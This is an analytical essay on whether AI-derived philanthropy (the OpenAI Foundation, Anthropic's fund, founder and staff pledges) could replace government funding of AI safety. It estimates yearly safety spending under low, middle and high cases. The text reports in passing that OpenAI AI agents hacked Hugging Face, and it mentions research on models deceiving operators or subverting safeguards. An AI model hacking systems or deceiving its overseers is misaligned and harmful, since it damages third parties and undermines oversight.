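# Whether private wealth from AI makes state funding of AI safety unnecessary

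## The usual path from charity to state, and the claim that AI wealth ends it

AI safety funding is money for research, testing, policy work and oversight that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It pays for experiments on whether a model will deceive the people who run it, tests of how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the work of people who draft rules for such cases. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), also run their own safety teams, but that internal spending is not normally counted as AI safety funding. A handful of rich donors funded the field for most of its short history, and governments began funding it late.

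Like AI safety, work against other dangers often began with charity, but then came a *state handoff*, the point at which governments take over work that charity began by paying for it, taking authority over it, or both. AI safety might be an exception. Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic have created charitable holdings and pledges worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the field may never need government funding. The *replacement claim* is the strong version of this idea, that private wealth from AI makes a state handoff of AI safety funding unnecessary.

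### Why donors go first

A foundation doesn't answer to voters or customers, so it can back projects that may fail or take decades to produce results. *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary* (McKey, 2025) describes this as a supply of risk capital for long-term problems. But even the richest philanthropist cannot provide a successful programme to everyone forever, according to Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford. He said such a programme has to grow through the market or, "more likely, through government", in a July 2026 debate with Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (*What should we do about all this AI money?*, Asterisk). On this account, the donor tests the programme, collects the evidence and then asks a legislature to adopt it.

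John D. Rockefeller funded a campaign against hookworm in the American South from 1909, and states and counties there continued the work through permanent health departments. The MacArthur Foundation funded some of the work that led to the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the US government paid to secure and dismantle leftover Soviet weapons.

Nuclear security also has an example of a failed handoff. The MacArthur Foundation ended its nuclear programme in 2024, leaving the field with less money. According to Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, MacArthur had been giving about $15 million of the $47 million a year that private donors spent on nuclear security. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that nearly half of the ten anchor organisations in its final round of support found some replacement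 funding, and that most of the ten worried about keeping up their work.

A shortage of public money does not explain this. Toma puts US government spending on the nuclear side at $63.4 billion a year, more than a thousand times what donors spent. But governments spend that money on their own security goals, and much of what donors supported was independent analysis and public pressure, which Toma calls a check on governments. A state is unlikely to fund its own critics, so governments may not take over some charitable work, however large their budgets.

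Berger would go further and deny that a handoff is always the right measure of success. His example in Asterisk is a malaria vaccine. The people it would save can't vote in American elections and have too little money to influence drug companies, so both the state and the market neglect them, and charity may have to keep paying. Reich answers that durable solutions still need a working state in the country concerned, and that charity without one is a worthy second best. Both agree that donors should pay early, but they disagree about whether a field that still depends on donations after thirty years has in some way failed.

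### The bill and the authority

When people say that a state "took over" a piece of work, they may mean that it now pays the researchers and testers whom a donor used to pay. They may instead mean that it took over the authority. In AI safety, that is mostly enforcement power, meaning the legal ability to demand information from a company, impose penalties on it, or stop an activity without the company's consent.

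Governments have already funded AI safety and exercised authority over AI developers separately. The US National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic research, committed $20 million to AI safety grants over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from a charity, Open Philanthropy. The programme helped fund research but carried no authority, since a professor with a federal grant cannot make a developer hand over a model. Several US states have used their authority to pass laws that require AI developers to be more open about their models. Those laws probably cost the states little, because the companies do most of the work of complying.

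Even when charity funds safety work, a company may control whether it can happen. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models and code, and OpenAI brought in outside groups to analyse the breach. One of them was Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He seems to be right about the funding. But Redwood was able to analyse the breach because OpenAI invited it, and a larger grant would not have given it the right to do so if OpenAI had refused.

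So private wealth from AI could pay for AI safety work in place of the state without replacing the state's authority. People who debate whether it can replace the state are likely to misunderstand each other unless they say whether they mean the funding or the authority.

### Who paid before 2026

The yearly totals below are rough estimates of past funding. The figures for 2015 to 2017 come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), and the 2024 figure comes from the January 2025 update of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The 2025 total is the sum of the amounts listed for funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). According to the bulletin, some money may be counted twice because funders also give to one another.

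| Year | Estimated total | From Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3.28 million | no figure |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | no figure |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | no figure |
| 2024 | $111.2 million | $63.6 million (57%) |
| 2025 | about $554 million | about $400 million (72%) |

Open Philanthropy grew out of the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). For years the next largest donor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, compared with Open Philanthropy's $46 million.

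The apparent fivefold jump from 2024 to 2025 is partly due to how the money was counted. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation's own funding for technical safety, security and building up the field doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. The 2024 figure for this one donor is larger than the table's total for the whole field. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) uses an even wider definition. It puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023 and at about twenty times AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That ratio implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, compared with $111 million in the table's narrower count. Any comparison between private and public money has the same problem, because the result depends on what each total includes.

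Coefficient Giving remains the dominant donor under the changed definition. If its own figure of $351 million for 2025 replaces the bulletin's $400 million, its share is still about 70 percent. In the 2025 appeal, the organisation concedes that it makes up "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. It says, for example, that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more worth funding. It also supports Asterisk and is the main funder of Transformer, both of which cover the field and disclose the funding.

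Relying on a few fortunes has already gone wrong once. The Future Fund, whose money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and recipients had to return many of the later grants.

Governments provided some money, but not much. The only government source in the 2024 count is the National Science Foundation, whose $10 million is less than the roughly $13 million in outside grants from AI companies and their industry body. The exception is Britain, whose government announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI models. That was well over twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year, though the British money was to last longer than a year.

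Some small handoffs from charity to state had also begun. Open Philanthropy paid for Cybench, a Stanford test of whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and national AI safety institutes adopted it. It also supported Redwood's early research on safeguards that work even when a model tries to subvert them, and the UK AI Security Institute now pursues this research too. So up to the end of 2025, AI safety looked like an early case of the usual pattern.

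### From shares to grants

The new money starts as equity, which is part-ownership of a company. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company and owns about a quarter of it, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Equity cannot pay a researcher's salary until somebody sells it. Shareholders in a private company usually have to wait for a stock market listing or for a special sale that the company arranges. After a listing, insiders may not sell until a lock-up period ends.

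Donors then often put the shares, or the cash from them, in a charitable vehicle before any money reaches a working charity. A private foundation is a grantmaking charity that usually draws on one person, family or company, and US law requires it to pay out about 5 percent of its assets a year. A donor-advised fund is an account at a larger charity. The donor gets the full tax benefit on the day of the gift and recommends grants later, with no yearly minimum, so the money can stay there for decades. The size of a holding is therefore a poor guide to how much will reach a laboratory in a given year. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), the essay that brought wide attention to the subject, forecasts $37–100 billion a year in intended giving to all causes.

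### What the replacement claim has to assume

For the claim to hold in full, four things must be true.

1. Private spending will exceed what governments are likely to budget.
2. Enough of that spending will go to AI safety, when the same donors also care about other causes.
3. Money was the main thing that states added in earlier handoffs.
4. Donors can buy whatever else states provide, or the field can do without it.

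The premises rest on different kinds of evidence, so each needs its own test. Comparing private spending with public budgets is arithmetic, provided both figures are yearly spending and not the size of the holdings. How much goes to safety depends on what donors choose, and even a donor with an early and serious interest in safety may give it only a modest share. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* reports that Open Philanthropy had given about $2.8 billion since 2017, about 12 percent of it to AI safety.

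Nunn–Lugar counts somewhat against the premise about earlier handoffs. The American money mattered a great deal, but a foundation with the same sum could not have negotiated with Moscow over its warheads. Donors can hire engineers and rent computers, but it is harder for them to buy enforcement power or legitimacy, the standing that gives people affected by a decision reason to accept the decider's right to make it.

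A more modest position is that donors can pay for the research while governments make and enforce the rules. This position needs only the premises about budgets and about the share for safety, and someone could hold it and still want a handoff of authority. The plausibility of either this position or the stronger claim should not count as support for the other.

Hardly anyone seems to claim outright that private wealth from AI makes state funding of AI safety unnecessary. Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, predicts abundant money and worries that too few organisations exist to absorb it, which is different from saying that governments can stay out. Reich complained in Asterisk that government is "the missing actor" in Ransohoff's essay, which gives roles to donors, intermediaries and the founders of new organisations, but leaving the state out of a plan is not the same as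 arguing that nobody needs it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes closer in spirit when he writes, in a passage that McKey quotes, that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic". But that would make charity as dispensable as the state, and it doesn't address who should pay for safety.

The people closest to the expected donations mostly say the opposite. Berger told Smith that philanthropy should fund these public goods "before the government is ready to regulate", and that regulators could later hire the experts whom charity had trained. Anthropic, whose shares would fund much of the expected giving, says that transparency laws are no longer sufficient and that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims and enforce safe practices. The strong form of the replacement claim is therefore inferred from forecasts and omissions. It is still worth testing,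 because a donor can act on it without stating it, for instance by funding a private testing laboratory without considering who could make a company give it access.

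## What AI companies, their founders and their staff have promised to give

Testing whether private money will outspend governments requires knowing what donors have promised. The usual headline figures combine shares that a nonprofit already owns, shares that a company has put in its own subsidiary, gifts that employees have pledged through a workplace scheme, and a statement of intent by seven founders. Nearly all of what has been promised is stock in OpenAI or Anthropic, so its value changes with the share price.

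### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation held assets worth about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times, whose report is quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion was equity in OpenAI's commercial company and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The foundation started the year with about $14 million. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left the foundation with a stake of about 26 percent, not counting the rights, and made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

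OpenAI was a private company at the end of 2025, so that estimate was not based on a stock market price. If a 26 percent stake was worth $140.2 billion, the whole company was worth about $540 billion. The Times judged that the stake had "almost certainly increased" in value since then, because investors kept valuing OpenAI more highly. More recently, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) repeats the year-end figure, but the same outlet also reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections. The $167 billion estimate is almost a year old, and the true figure today could be much higher or somewhat lower.

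The foundation has committed $25 billion of this wealth to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for work on the problems that more capable AI will bring. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme. Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, writes in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the programme will start with biosecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on children. For model safety, the foundation plans to support independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Taylor doesn't say when the foundation will spend the $25 billion or how it will divide the money between the two programmes. The board set the commitment and could presumably revise it.

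Actual grants have been much smaller. The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, though it held its large stake for only the last two months of that year. Taylor then expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. According to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the foundation approved $1 billion in commitments in the eight months to early December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars. That meets Taylor's target only if commitments not yet paid are counted.

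The first $1 billion includes early spending from the $25 billion, which comes out of the $167 billion, so adding the three sums would count some of the money three times.

The OpenAI Foundation doesn't seem to be subject to the 5 percent minimum payout for private foundations, which would come to more than $8 billion a year on the end-2025 valuation. The Times notes that the foundation "is not private", meaning that it isn't legally a private foundation. Its charitable status restricts what the money can be used for, which makes the pool more secure than any of Anthropic's, but the board can decide how fast to spend it.

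### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares have had a public price since 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the offering was for 980 million shares at $83 each, above the marketed range of $70 to $78. It raised a record $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. The stock opened at $111.50, closed its first day at $97.17, and had fallen to $87.64 by the close on 23 November.

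Nearly all of the money raised went to the company, not to charity. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes a further private sale of $26 billion of stock to seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom. The banks that ran the public offering also used an option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to nearly $120 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold stock. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and intends to spend it on general corporate purposes such as computing power. The listing matters to charities because it gives donors a market in which to sell their shares.

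Most donors can't sell their shares on that market yet. Most shareholders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which would end in mid-May 2027, or sooner if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results before then. The co-founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, or until the company reports its third-quarter results for 2027, although they can sell some of their shares at around 180 days. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares before the spring, so they can't avoid the wait by donating the stock for a charity to sell.

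Giving away shares also has little effect on who controls Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but generally no vote. A single Class F share has no claim on profits but gives a company owned by the co-founders 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. The founders could therefore give away most of their wealth and keep that majority, though a separate trust elects most of the board.

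Charities that receive Anthropic stock may likewise get money without influence. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the listing documents include two irrevocable proxies, which permanently transfer charitable shareholders' voting rights to chief executive Dario Amodei. This may not matter to a charity that only wants to sell its shares and make grants, but one that hoped to influence Anthropic's conduct as a shareholder would need another way to do so.

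### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

A month before its listing, Anthropic announced a fund that would hold 5 percent of its shares for public purposes, if stockholders approved. They presumably did, because Anthropic had contributed 846.8 million shares by the time it filed its listing documents on 26 October, according to Canelakes. Those shares were 5 percent of the fully diluted total at the end of June, but they are a slightly smaller percentage now because Anthropic issued new shares in November. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price and $74 billion at the close on 23 November.

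The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The more usual choice, a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, has to keep its assets in charitable use and can't return them to the donor. Anthropic explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it wanted "adjustability between different forms of giving". It might, for example, make large donations to ordinary nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people. Its main example is the disruption that AI could cause for workers, which it thinks may call for bolder approaches than research grants. Anthropic's own safety research will stay inside the company because it also has commercial value.

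The argument for flexibility is reasonable, but using a subsidiary weakens the guarantee. An outside charity would own the shares and could resist if Anthropic wanted them back. A subsidiary lacks that independence, so the protection depends on the fund's internal rules and on Anthropic's wish to keep a public promise. Anthropic has published one firm restriction, that none of the fund's Anthropic stock will go to lobbying or political giving in any country. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted in October that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its support. A month later, Anthropic was still promising governance details in the coming months and had announced no timetable for distributing money.

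Anthropic's board can also enlarge the fund by adding another 2 percent of the company's shares for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Canelakes cites a report by TechCrunch, a technology news site, that the baseline is the $83 offer price. The first addition would then become possible at about $124.50 a share, when 2 percent of Anthropic would be worth roughly $45 billion. The second could become possible at $166 if Anthropic measures each step from the original baseline, or at about $187 if it measures from the previous step. The board may choose to add nothing, so these shares are not promised.

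Anthropic's commitments outside the fund are far smaller. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market, $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million to a donor-advised fund for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money has gone to four recipients, including a food bank and a winter shelter. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is policy spending and doesn't count as charity.

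### Gifts from Anthropic's staff

About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares to charity through a programme in which the company matches their pledges. It gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion more, both valued at $95 a share.

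Those two figures imply an average match of about 2.3 to 1. If every pledge is matched at one of the two rates, roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must get the higher one, so most of this money comes from people who joined early. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press report. If half of them made all the pledges, the average is nearly $9 million each. The real distribution is probably very uneven, and a few hundred early employees may control much of the total.

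Because of the match, charities receive four fewer shares for each share that a longer-serving employee decides not to give. The company's side of the arrangement, however, is set out in a written plan that Anthropic filed with its listing documents. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that the financial figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors already included a non-cash expense for its charitable giving. The company pays the match in non-voting Class N stock, which generally converts to ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells to an unrelated buyer, so the lack of a vote shouldn't reduce what a charity receives by much.

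Many employees are likely to give through donor-advised funds, and Anthropic works with providers of these funds, such as Daffy. Employees can't take back what they give to such a fund, but the money may stay there for years before it reaches a charity. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, expects people who work in AI to give quickly because they can already see its effects. He may be right, although his company benefits when they open accounts. It is also unclear how easily employees can back out of a pledge before they transfer the shares.

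### The founders' pledge

The co-founders' promise to give 80 percent of their equity is the largest of the Anthropic pools. Each of the seven owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own about 1.68 billion shares, and 80 percent of that is about 1.34 billion. Those shares are worth about $112 billion at the $83 offer price, which matches the figure the Associated Press reported.

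Less than a month before the listing, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same promise at the latest private price, which works out at about $59 a share. No founder promised anything more between October and November, and the number of shares barely changed, if at all, so the extra $32 billion came entirely from the share price.

Anthropic describes the pledges in its listing documents as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders haven't settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. Anthropic may have needed to disclose this, since investors would want to know whether the founders are bound to sell a large block of stock. A charity has no claim against a founder who gives less or waits until 2050 to give, though the wording doesn't show that any founder plans to back out.

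Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thinks AI donors may act faster, because they believe the technology is both very dangerous and very promising. The Anthropic founders have also been interested in giving for longer than most of the newly rich. Jared Kaplan recalls discussing with Amodei which charitable causes do the most good when they were both doctoral students. That history makes a complete reversal unlikely, but it is little guide to which causes they will choose now. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one co-founder will soon donate to the Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

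### Other AI fortunes

No one else with an AI fortune seems to have published a pledge on this scale. The closest case is Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, who invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. This may be one of the firmer commitments in AI philanthropy, since the couple have already given up the shares, but neither the nonprofit's name nor the size of the stake is public.

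Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer, has a foundation with about $16 billion. Fortune reported in November 2026 that most of the foundation's 2025 giving went to another Musk nonprofit. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, and each stake is larger than the co-founders' combined holding. These are commercial investments, and nothing obliges either company to give the gains away. Forecasts such as Ransohoff's $37 billion or more a year therefore depend on a great deal of giving that nobody has yet promised.

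### Adding the pools together

The most widely quoted total for Anthropic is TechCrunch's $156 billion, which covers the Public Benefit Fund, the staff pledges and the company's match at about $95 a share. It leaves out the founders. The well-known $112 billion figure for the founders assumes a price of $83 a share, so adding the two to get $268 billion would mix share prices from different dates.

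Multiplying every share count by the same price avoids the mistake. The share counts for staff and for the match in the table below are TechCrunch's estimates divided by $95.

| Anthropic pool | Shares | At $83 (offer price) | At $87.64 (23 November close) | At $95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $74 billion | $80 billion |
| Staff pledges | about 242 million | $20 billion | $21 billion | $23 billion |
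| Company match | about 558 million | $46 billion | $49 billion | $53 billion |
| Founders' pledge | about 1,344 million | $112 billion | $118 billion | $128 billion |
| **Total** | **about 2,991 million** | **$248 billion** | **$262 billion** | **$284 billion** |

The total equals almost 18 percent of the company's fully diluted shares in June. Anthropic said in October that the fund and earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20 percent, so the estimate is probably about right. Each one-dollar change in the share price changes the total by about $3 billion. Even the lowest total assumes that donors could sell at the market price, which is doubtful for a block about three times as large as the largest public offering on record. They would probably have to sell over several years or accept a lower price.

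Adding OpenAI's $167 billion has the same problem, but more severely, because that figure is eleven months older and depends on an estimate of a private company's value. Reporting the two figures separately is safer.

A single total would also hide how binding each promise is, so the ranking below runs from most to least binding. The order of the staff gifts and the Public Benefit Fund is debatable. Anthropic has already moved the fund's shares, while many employees have not yet handed theirs over. But an employee's gift permanently leaves both the employee and the company, whereas a subsidiary that Anthropic controls still holds the fund's shares.

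| Pool | Size | Who decides on grants | What makes it binding | When the money is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | The foundation's board | A nonprofit already owns the assets | As the foundation raises cash; no minimum payout seems to apply |
| 2. Staff gifts and company match | $66 billion at $83 | Mainly the employees | A written matching plan; completed gifts are final | Mostly from spring 2027; donor-advised funds have no yearly minimum |
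| 3. Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion at $83 | Anthropic, under rules it has yet to publish | Anthropic has moved the shares, but into a company it owns | No timetable |
| 4. Founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 | Each founder | Only the founders' word | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| 5. Optional 2 percent additions to the fund | About $45 billion for the first, at $124.50 | Anthropic, as for the fund | Nothing; the board may decline | Only if the share price rises far enough |

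## Estimating how much could reach AI safety each year

The amounts promised so far are holdings, but the replacement claim depends on how much donors spend on AI safety in a typical year. A rough estimate needs four numbers:

*yearly safety money = value of the holding × fraction honoured × payout rate × safety share*

The fraction honoured is the share of promised money that donors give. The payout rate is the share of a charitable holding that its owner spends in a year, and the safety share is the part of that spending that goes to AI safety. Suppose donors promise $100 billion and give half of it. At a payout rate of 5 percent, that $50 billion funds $2.5 billion in grants a year. With a safety share of 10 percent, AI safety receives $250 million a year, or 0.25 percent of the original promise.

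### The forecasts for all causes

The best-known forecasts use only two of the four numbers, the value of the holdings and the payout rate. In May 2026 Ransohoff counted $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees. Spending 10 percent of that $370 billion total each year gives $37 billion. The upper figure of about $100 billion assumes both companies double in value and donors spend 15 percent a year. Both estimates assume everyone keeps their promises.

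Some of the forecast's inputs are already out of date. Ransohoff assumed the founders owned 13 percent of a company worth $900 billion. They turned out to own roughly 10 percent of one worth about $1.5 trillion, so their pledge is worth more than in the forecast. The forecast, made in May, also predates the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

Berger's forecast of about $40 billion a year depends on the same spending rate as Ransohoff's, which is the main reason the two agree. He told Smith in September that this would be the total "if they spend as fast as Nan modeled". In the July debate in Asterisk, he started from perhaps $400 billion in assets and called a 10 percent spending rate "not a crazy assumption", but warned that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests. Both forecasts cover all causes, from malaria to farm animals, not just AI safety.

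A lower payout rate greatly reduces the estimate. In *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*, Vota (2026) applied the 5 percent minimum payout for private foundations to three pools of AI wealth and got about $17 billion a year.

### How much of a promise becomes spending

The fraction honoured matters most for the founders' pledge, which they can revoke. The closest precedent is probably the Giving Pledge, through which some of the world's richest people have, since 2010, publicly promised to donate most of their fortunes. In Fortune (2026), two advisers to technology donors call the follow-through "underwhelming". They attribute this more to inadequate infrastructure for large-scale giving than to the donors' intentions, and they expect the new donors to meet the same obstacles.

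David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give little or nothing early on. But he thinks Anthropic's founders will eventually follow through, since there is little else to do with so much money. A founder could keep the promise in full by giving everything away in 2045, but that would add nothing to budgets in 2028. The assumption below that half of the founders' money is available is therefore a guess about when they will give as well as whether they will.

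Estimates of the payout rate differ by a factor of more than ten. Ransohoff argues that 10 percent is conservative because foundations pay out 5 to 9 percent a year on average and donor-advised funds pay out 20 to 25 percent. Reich replied in Asterisk that giving rates among the wealthy stayed at about 1 to 1.5 percent a year through two earlier waves of new fortunes. Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, puts the rate at about 1.2 percent of assets, and Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* quotes him approvingly.

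The 1.2 percent figure compares the gifts of the ultra-wealthy with all their assets, including money they never meant to give away, while the 20 percent figure compares grants with money that donors have already put in a charitable account. Reich's low rate is therefore a reasonable guide to how much founders who still hold their own shares will give, but a poor guide to how much a donor-advised fund will pay out. Using it as a payout rate after already discounting for broken promises partly double-counts donors' reluctance to give.

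The average payout rate for donor-advised funds may mislead too. Reich pointed out that the industry doesn't publish payouts fund by fund, and that some donors empty their accounts within a few years while others leave the money there for life. If a few hundred early Anthropic employees control most of the staff money, its average payout rate will depend on how quickly they give.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants came to $7.6 million in 2024, according to Telemundo Nebraska's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. At this year's pace of $1 billion in eight months, it would approve $1.5 billion over a full year, or about 0.9 percent of its assets at the end of 2025. So the largest pool is currently committing money at close to Reich's rate, though its giving is growing very fast. Berger suspects that the foundation will eventually become a private foundation and have to pay out 5 percent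 of its assets a year, more than five times its current rate.

### What donors have actually spent on safety

The OpenAI Foundation's announced grants give a rough idea of what share of its funding goes to AI safety. The figure for economic research comes from the website Mentat, and the others come from the foundation's announcements: Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026), and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

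| OpenAI Foundation programme, 2026 | Announced grants |
|---|---|
| Research on AI and the economy | $250 million |
| AI resilience | more than $130 million |
| Public datasets for health research | more than $125 million |
| AI for Alzheimer's disease and other life sciences | $100 million |
| Community nonprofits | $50 million |
| **Total** | **about $655 million** |

AI resilience accounts for about 20 percent of this total, but only part of that programme is AI safety. Zaremba divides it into biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people, without saying how much each will get. If the four areas got equal amounts, model safety would get about 5 percent of the foundation's announced grants. Counting biosecurity and cybersecurity as AI safety too would raise the share to about 15 percent. The foundation has approved roughly $345 million beyond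 the grants in the table, so the real share could be quite different. The share was close to zero in 2025, when, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织* (2026), $40.5 million of the year's grants went to 208 American nonprofits, mainly for community work and wider access to AI's opportunities.

Coefficient Giving spends a much larger share on safety. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Its $351 million for AI safety was about a third of that. Berger also reports that total giving rose by more than 50 percent, which implies a 2024 total of roughly $670 million. About 25 percent of the 2024 money went to AI safety by the organisation's own count, but the share was under 10 percent by the narrower count that put its safety grants at $63.6 million. The choice of definition therefore makes a larger difference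 to the figure than a year of rapid growth did.

Coefficient is probably not typical, because it took up AI safety a decade ago. Berger expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety, but groups working on other causes are also seeking money from the new donors. A campaign against factory farming raised $2.3 million through the charity FarmKind, and its organisers held dinners at AI companies to discuss animal welfare with employees, according to a separate article in Fortune (2026). The Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues in *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* that work in poor countries could use the whole windfall.

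The Public Benefit Fund may give very little to AI safety, since Anthropic's main example of its use is addressing disruption to workers. If the fund gives nothing to safety and the OpenAI Foundation gives 5 percent, Anthropic's founders and staff would have to give about 22 percent of their donations to safety for the average across all the pools to reach 10 percent. This assumes that half of the founders' pledge is available and that every pool pays out at the same rate. People who chose to work at a company that presents itself as focused on safety could give that much, but it is about twice the share that Open Philanthropy gave to safety over its first several years.

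### Three cases

The three cases below apply the formula to the four main pools. They are illustrative and have no assigned probabilities. They use the OpenAI Foundation's valuation at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's share price of about $88 on 23 November 2026.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation ($167 billion) | $83.5 billion | $167 billion | $167 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund ($74 billion) | $37 billion | $74 billion | $74 billion |
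| Staff gifts and company match ($70 billion) | $35 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| Founders' pledge ($118 billion) | nothing | $59 billion | $118 billion |
| Total available | $155.5 billion | $370 billion | $429 billion |
| Payout rate | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Yearly spending on all causes | $1.6 billion | $18.5 billion | $42.9 billion |
| Safety share | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| **Yearly spending on AI safety** | **about $80 million** | **about $1.9 billion** | **about $8.6 billion** |

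In the low case, the founders give nothing and the other pools lose half their value because share prices fall or donors hold back. The new money would then add only about a seventh to the $554 million that the field received in 2025. The middle case would add more than three times that amount. The high case, at $42.9 billion for all causes, is close to the public forecasts by Ransohoff and Berger. Taking $40 billion a year as the central estimate therefore means assuming a payout rate at the top of this range.

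The high result is about 110 times the low one. The payout rate contributes a factor of 10, the safety share a factor of 4, and the amount available a factor of less than 3. The order is the same when only one assumption is changed at a time.

| Change to the middle case | Result at the lower setting | Result at the higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Payout rate of 1% or 10% | $370 million | $3.7 billion |
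| Safety share of 5% or 20% | $925 million | $3.7 billion |
| Founders give nothing or everything | $1.6 billion | $2.1 billion |

The founders' pledge is the least binding of the main promises, but it changes the middle estimate by only about 16 percent in either direction. The OpenAI Foundation's spending rate matters more. If the foundation paid out 5 percent of its assets a year and gave 10 percent of that to safety, it would supply $835 million of the $1.85 billion. At its current payout rate of about 0.9 percent, with the same share going to safety, it would supply roughly $150 million.

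None of these amounts is a permanent income. If the share price stopped rising, a holding that paid out 10 percent of its value each year would shrink by half in about seven years. Donors who expect the most dangerous period to come soon might accept that. Reich noted that people who believe AI will bring abundance within 10 or 20 years have a strong reason to spend now.

### Whether the field could use the money

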